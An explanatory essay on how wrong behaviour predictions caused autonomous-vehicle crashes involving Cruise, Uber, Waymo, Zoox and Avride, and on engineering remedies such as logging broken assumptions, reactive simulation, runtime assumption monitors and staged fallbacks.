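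According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the car predicted that the Prius would turn right into its path, and a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard. The Prius then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear. In its crash report to the state, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022), Cruise added that its car had stopped before completing its turn. People in both vehicles received treatment for what the company called allegedly minor injuries.

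Once the car was in the junction, neither stopping nor driving on was safe against both of the Prius's possible intentions.

| | Prius turns right | Prius goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car stops | No collision | Prius hits its side |
| Cruise car drives on | Front-end collision, as the car predicted | Probably no collision |

The last cell is an inference from the damage to the rear door, panel and wheel. If the car had been two metres further on, it would probably have avoided the collision.

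After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns, reduced the area where they drove, and updated the software on 6 July. It later recalled the old version, which had run on 80 vehicles. The police named the Prius as the "party at most fault". RSS is designed to assign fault, but knowing who was at fault does not show whether the prediction was good enough. Shepardson (2022), in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, reported that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said the software could "incorrectly predict" another vehicle's path.

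Cruise counted one such incident in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A single event leaves the true rate very uncertain. If the rate were 1 in 26,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing at most one incident in that many turns. A fleet making 1,000 such turns a day would have a crash every four months at the observed rate, or every 26 days at the higher one. The count also seems to leave out turns in which the car made the same mistake but wasn't hit.

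### What other assumptions would have done

Suppose the car takes 5 s to get from the stop line past the last oncoming lane. If the environment module caps oncoming traffic at the 25 mph speed limit, the car will accept any gap above 56 m. At 40 mph, the Prius covers 56 m in 3.1 s and arrives while the car is still crossing. Under a worst-case assumption of 60 mph, the car needs a gap of 134 m. It would then have waited for the Prius, but on a busy street it would also have waited for nearly every other oncoming car.

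A constant-velocity prediction would have given the right direction for the Prius, which went straight, but the wrong one for cars that turn from that lane. A planner that assumed reciprocity would have relied on the Prius to brake for the stopped car, and the Prius did not brake in time.

The failed prediction came from a traffic rule. Cruise argued that the Prius's position in the right-turn lane reasonably indicated a right turn, but the Prius was already breaking the speed limit. Koschi and colleagues' method drops a rule once somebody violates it, though dropping only the speed rule would have left the predicted right turn in place. The module would also have needed to rely less on the other rules once one was broken.

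The Prius's speed was evidence about its driver's intention. If the corner has a radius of 10 m and drivers accept a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², they can turn at √(5 × 10) = 7.1 m/s, or 16 mph. A driver slowing to that speed from 40 mph at a comfortable 3 m/s² must start braking 45 m before the corner, about 2.5 s away. Even a driver braking at 7 m/s² must start 19 m before it. If the Prius was still doing 40 mph inside 45 m, it was probably going straight on, and inside 19 m it almost certainly was. A belief that included both types could have shifted within that interval, although perhaps too late for a car already in the junction.

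A contingency planner that accounted for both possible intentions would have found no safe way to continue from the middle of the junction, so it would have had to decide at the stop line whether to enter. Waiting there was safe under either intention.

Cruise's filing does not establish whether the Prius driver had meant to go straight all along or steered out of the turn lane because the Cruise car had stopped in front of the side street. In the second case, a better forecast of the Prius would not have been enough unless it was conditioned on the controller's own braking.

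### A pedestrian whose past the system discarded

The fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 had a different cause. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber's system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the system gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It gave objects of class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

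The system repeatedly changed its classification of the woman as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Between 5.2 and 1.5 s before the impact, it alternately predicted that she would stay where she was and that she would travel along the next lane. At 1.5 s it treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her, and at 1.2 s it determined that this would no longer work. A module that had kept her earlier positions and assumed constant velocity would probably have predicted the crossing several seconds earlier.

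The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system also limited the increase in deceleration to 5 m/s² per second, so even without the delay, braking from 1.2 s before the impact could have cut the car's speed by only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. When braking within its limits could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

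Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to keep operators attentive. The company's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the system's design did not account for jaywalkers.

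### A truck travelling backwards and a car that stopped

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers and nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, attributes the risk to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

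Assuming constant velocity would probably have worked here too. Narrower limits for the class "car" might have made things worse, because a towed car can keep moving at an angle to its wheels, which a car under its own power cannot do. The second collision also shows that failures in a fleet are not independent. Both cars ran the same software, so a situation that caused one to fail could cause the next to fail too.

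An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the robotaxi could predict that the car would continue into the lane, plan a path on that basis and then be unable to avoid a collision. Predicting that another car will pull out makes a robot more cautious only if it responds by braking. If it steers to pass behind the other car instead, its path is clear only if that car keeps moving.

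Zoox used simulation to establish that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. It resumed driverless operation on slower routes two days after the crash, and on the others after updating the software. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

Assuming constant velocity would not have helped here, since it predicts that a creeping car will keep creeping. Its apparent success in the other crashes is also weak evidence for using it. The cars in those crashes all used more elaborate predictors, so the crashes can only show where those predictors failed. Crashes of cars that assumed constant velocity would show where that assumption fails.

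### Logging every broken assumption

A designer who waits for collisions to test an assumption learns very slowly. Suppose an oncoming car was in the right-turn lane during one in ten of Cruise's 123,560 turns, and one in 200 of those cars went straight on. Logging each violation of the assumption that cars in that lane turn right would have produced about 62 records, enough to estimate the violation rate to within roughly 25%, whereas the collision count included only one event.

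To make such a log, the designer writes each assumption as something the robot can measure. For the robot in the aisle, these could include:

- The person moves at no more than 1.6 m/s.
- The person starts to slow within 0.5 s when the robot blocks the way, and slows by at least 1.5 m/s².
- The person stays within 0.5 m of the predicted position throughout the encounter.
- When the person acts, at least one type that fits the action has a probability above the threshold.

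For each assumption, the log should record how often it was tested as well as how often it failed. The second assumption is tested only when somebody has to slow down for the robot. If the robot always stops first, its log may contain no violations and still provide no evidence about whether people yield. The log should therefore also record what the robot was doing, especially because a change in its controller can cause an interaction-driven distribution shift.

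In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless-car company Avride after 16 crashes, including some in which cars changed lanes into other vehicles. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) raises the possibility of "inappropriate assertiveness". Avride then reviewed the reported incidents, along with near misses and occasions when the automated system disengaged. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) concludes that the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence" and without yielding properly to a vehicle alongside. The remedy restricts those manoeuvres and prevents lane changes when the car detects a potential conflict. Reviews of near misses and disengagements are most useful when engineers do them before a regulator asks.

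The log also has to continue after a repair. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether a Waymo update had stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses. The query covered 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the update was fully deployed, according to the online case registry The Machine Record. Nearly a year of driving followed the update, so that alone does not show that it had no effect. A better measure would be the number of incidents per school bus encountered, before and after the update.

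### What recorded traffic cannot show

Engineers often test new software by *log replay*, a simulation in which the other agents repeat their recorded movements whatever the robot does. This works well for checking perception. Uber ran software from September 2018 on the sensor data from Tempe and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original time of impact, and would have predicted her path and started to brake more than 4 s before impact. The recording is valid until the simulated braking starts, because the woman could not have responded to it any earlier.

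A recording can mislead once the robot moves differently, because the recorded person can't react to the change. Suppose a person in the aisle slowed to 0.96 m/s because the old controller kept the robot at 1.5 m/s. A new controller slows the robot to 1.2 m/s to let the person pass first. In the replay, the person still slows down, both reach the crossing after 5 s, and the new controller fails the test. A real person might have seen the robot slow and kept walking. A replay can also make a controller look safer than it is. If the old robot slowed first and the person then stopped to check a phone, a controller that slows the robot less will seem safe even if most people would have walked on.

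More recordings do not solve this. The designer wants to compare a person's responses to two different robot actions, but each encounter shows the response to only one. If the old controller always kept its speed, the recordings contain no responses to a robot that slowed. The designer can get that information by varying the robot's behaviour at random while it still has plenty of room to stop, for example by slowing early in half of the encounters. Random choice matters because otherwise the robot may slow mainly for people who already look determined to go first.

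Crash simulations depend on the same kind of assumption. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking, which was switched off during Uber's tests, would have handled the Tempe crash. It tried 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. In 17 of them, braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking straight at a constant speed. The car's video shows her looking towards it about a second before the impact. If she had stopped when she saw it, some of the 17 successful runs might have ended in a collision.

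On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had run out between queued cars near a school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed before braking as 17 mph and describes the child's injuries as minor. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published these preliminary facts in March. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Waymo said that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

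The comparison is sensitive to the modelled reaction time. For a car braking at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, starting to brake only about a quarter of a second later raises the speed at which it hits the child from 6 to 14 mph. If the modelled driver also begins at 17 mph, the comparison cannot show whether a careful driver would have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

### Reactive agents and people who do not yield

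In a *reactive simulation*, the other agents respond to what the robot does. This removes the main fault of log replay, but the designer now needs a model of how people react. If the controller uses the same model, the test shows only that the controller works when its assumptions are true. How a test represents people can greatly affect the results. Trautman and Patel's planner, for example, did much better in a crowd simulator than among recorded pedestrians.

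A designer can test each encounter twice, once with the other agents' recorded motion replayed and once with simulated agents that react to the robot. If the robot fails in the replay but passes with reactive agents, its safety depends on the modelled reaction, and the designer should look for evidence that people react that way. The reactive tests should also vary the agents' reaction delays and willingness to yield.

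The robot needs separate tests with people who never yield. Suppose 5% of people do not yield and the robot hits one in ten of them. It then collides in 0.5% of encounters, and 100 ordinary test encounters have a 61% chance of including no collisions. In 100 encounters with people who do not yield, the designer would expect about ten collisions. The designer can then estimate the overall collision rate by multiplying the failure rate in these tests by the share of such people in the log.

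A person who starts to give way and then changes their mind can be even harder for the robot to handle. In the aisle, if the person slows to 0.96 m/s, the robot decides to go first and passes its braking deadline at 2.9 s. If the person then speeds up to 1.6 m/s at 3 s and the robot keeps its speed, the two collide at about 3.85 s. If the robot instead brakes as soon as the person speeds up, they still touch at about 4 s, while the robot is moving at 0.33 m/s. Tests with only people who always yield and people who never yield would miss this failure.

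### Monitoring assumptions while the robot runs

An *assumption monitor* compares each new measurement with the controller's assumptions and triggers a response when an assumption fails. In Tempe, a monitor could have compared the prediction "standing still" with the pedestrian's measured movement. If she was walking at 1.3 m/s, that prediction was wrong by more than half a metre after 0.4 s. The repeated changes in her classification were also a warning. But a monitor can use such evidence only if it keeps its own record of positions, because the predictor discards its record.

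In Phoenix, a monitor could have looked for a vehicle that was not moving in the direction it faced. Cars in a fleet can also share alarms. If the first collision had made the other cars keep clear of that tow truck, the second might not have happened.

Uber's one-second delay shows how hard it is to set such a monitor. Suppose the robot takes ten readings a second, and 1% of them falsely indicate a violation. If a single reading can trigger the alarm, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 10 s. If it needs three in a row and the errors are independent, the chance falls to one in a million for each set of three readings, or roughly one false alarm in 28 hours. Sensor errors often persist, so the real rate would be higher. Waiting for two more readings also delays the response by 0.2 s. The robot in the aisle would have to begin braking at 2.7 s instead of 2.9 s to keep the same clearance,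 and a car at 40 mph would travel another 3.6 m before braking.

Some violations happen too suddenly for any monitor to catch in time. The Prius suddenly left the turn lane. Its speed could have raised doubts earlier, but many speeding drivers in a turn lane do turn, so raising an alarm for all of them would often be a mistake. The designer therefore has to choose how the robot responds to a mild warning, such as by restoring a discarded type or slowing slightly, as well as how it responds when an assumption has clearly failed.

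### When braking is the wrong fallback

The robot's response to a failed assumption relies on other assumptions. Hard braking, for example, assumes that whoever is behind can stop in time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 40 mph, one second apart. The front car brakes at 7 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and also brakes at 7 m/s². The rear car hits the front one while going about 10 m/s faster. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the rear car still brakes at 7 m/s², the 18 m gap shrinks by only about 6 m.

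In April 2024, two Zoox test cars braked unnecessarily hard and motorcycles hit both from behind, according to Zoox. One car had braked for a cyclist alongside, and the other for a collision it had wrongly predicted. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, so the figures do not show that the software caused them.

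Braking also assumes that the place where the robot stops is safe. The Cruise car in San Francisco stopped in the path of the Prius. Moving out of the way can be worse. In October 2023, another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian to the side of a San Francisco street, as Fortune (2024) reported. Consumer Recalls USA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* describes the defect as a collision detection system that could wrongly make the car pull over after a crash. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor bump, but only if the car has confirmed that nobody is underneath it. Avoiding one hazard can also lead a car into another. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

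Handing control to a human assumes that the human is watching and has time to act. Uber's system gave no warning when it began to suppress braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 s before the impact, too late for even an attentive driver to respond.

A designer should therefore define the fallback separately for each stage of a manoeuvre. Before an unprotected left turn, the car can wait at the stop line. Once it is across the oncoming lanes, the better fallback may be to clear them, so it should not enter until its exit will be clear whether the oncoming car turns or continues. The robot in the aisle can stop safely if its centre comes to rest at least 0.6 m before the person's line. If it is closer than that, stopping leaves it in the person's way, while continuing at 1.5 m/s takes it from 0.6 m before the line to 0.6 m beyond it in 0.8 s. Whether it should continue depends on how near the person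 is. If neither choice is safe, braking reduces the impact speed. The fallback needs the same tests as the planner, including the case where the person changes their mind, because it takes over when the planner's forecast has failed.
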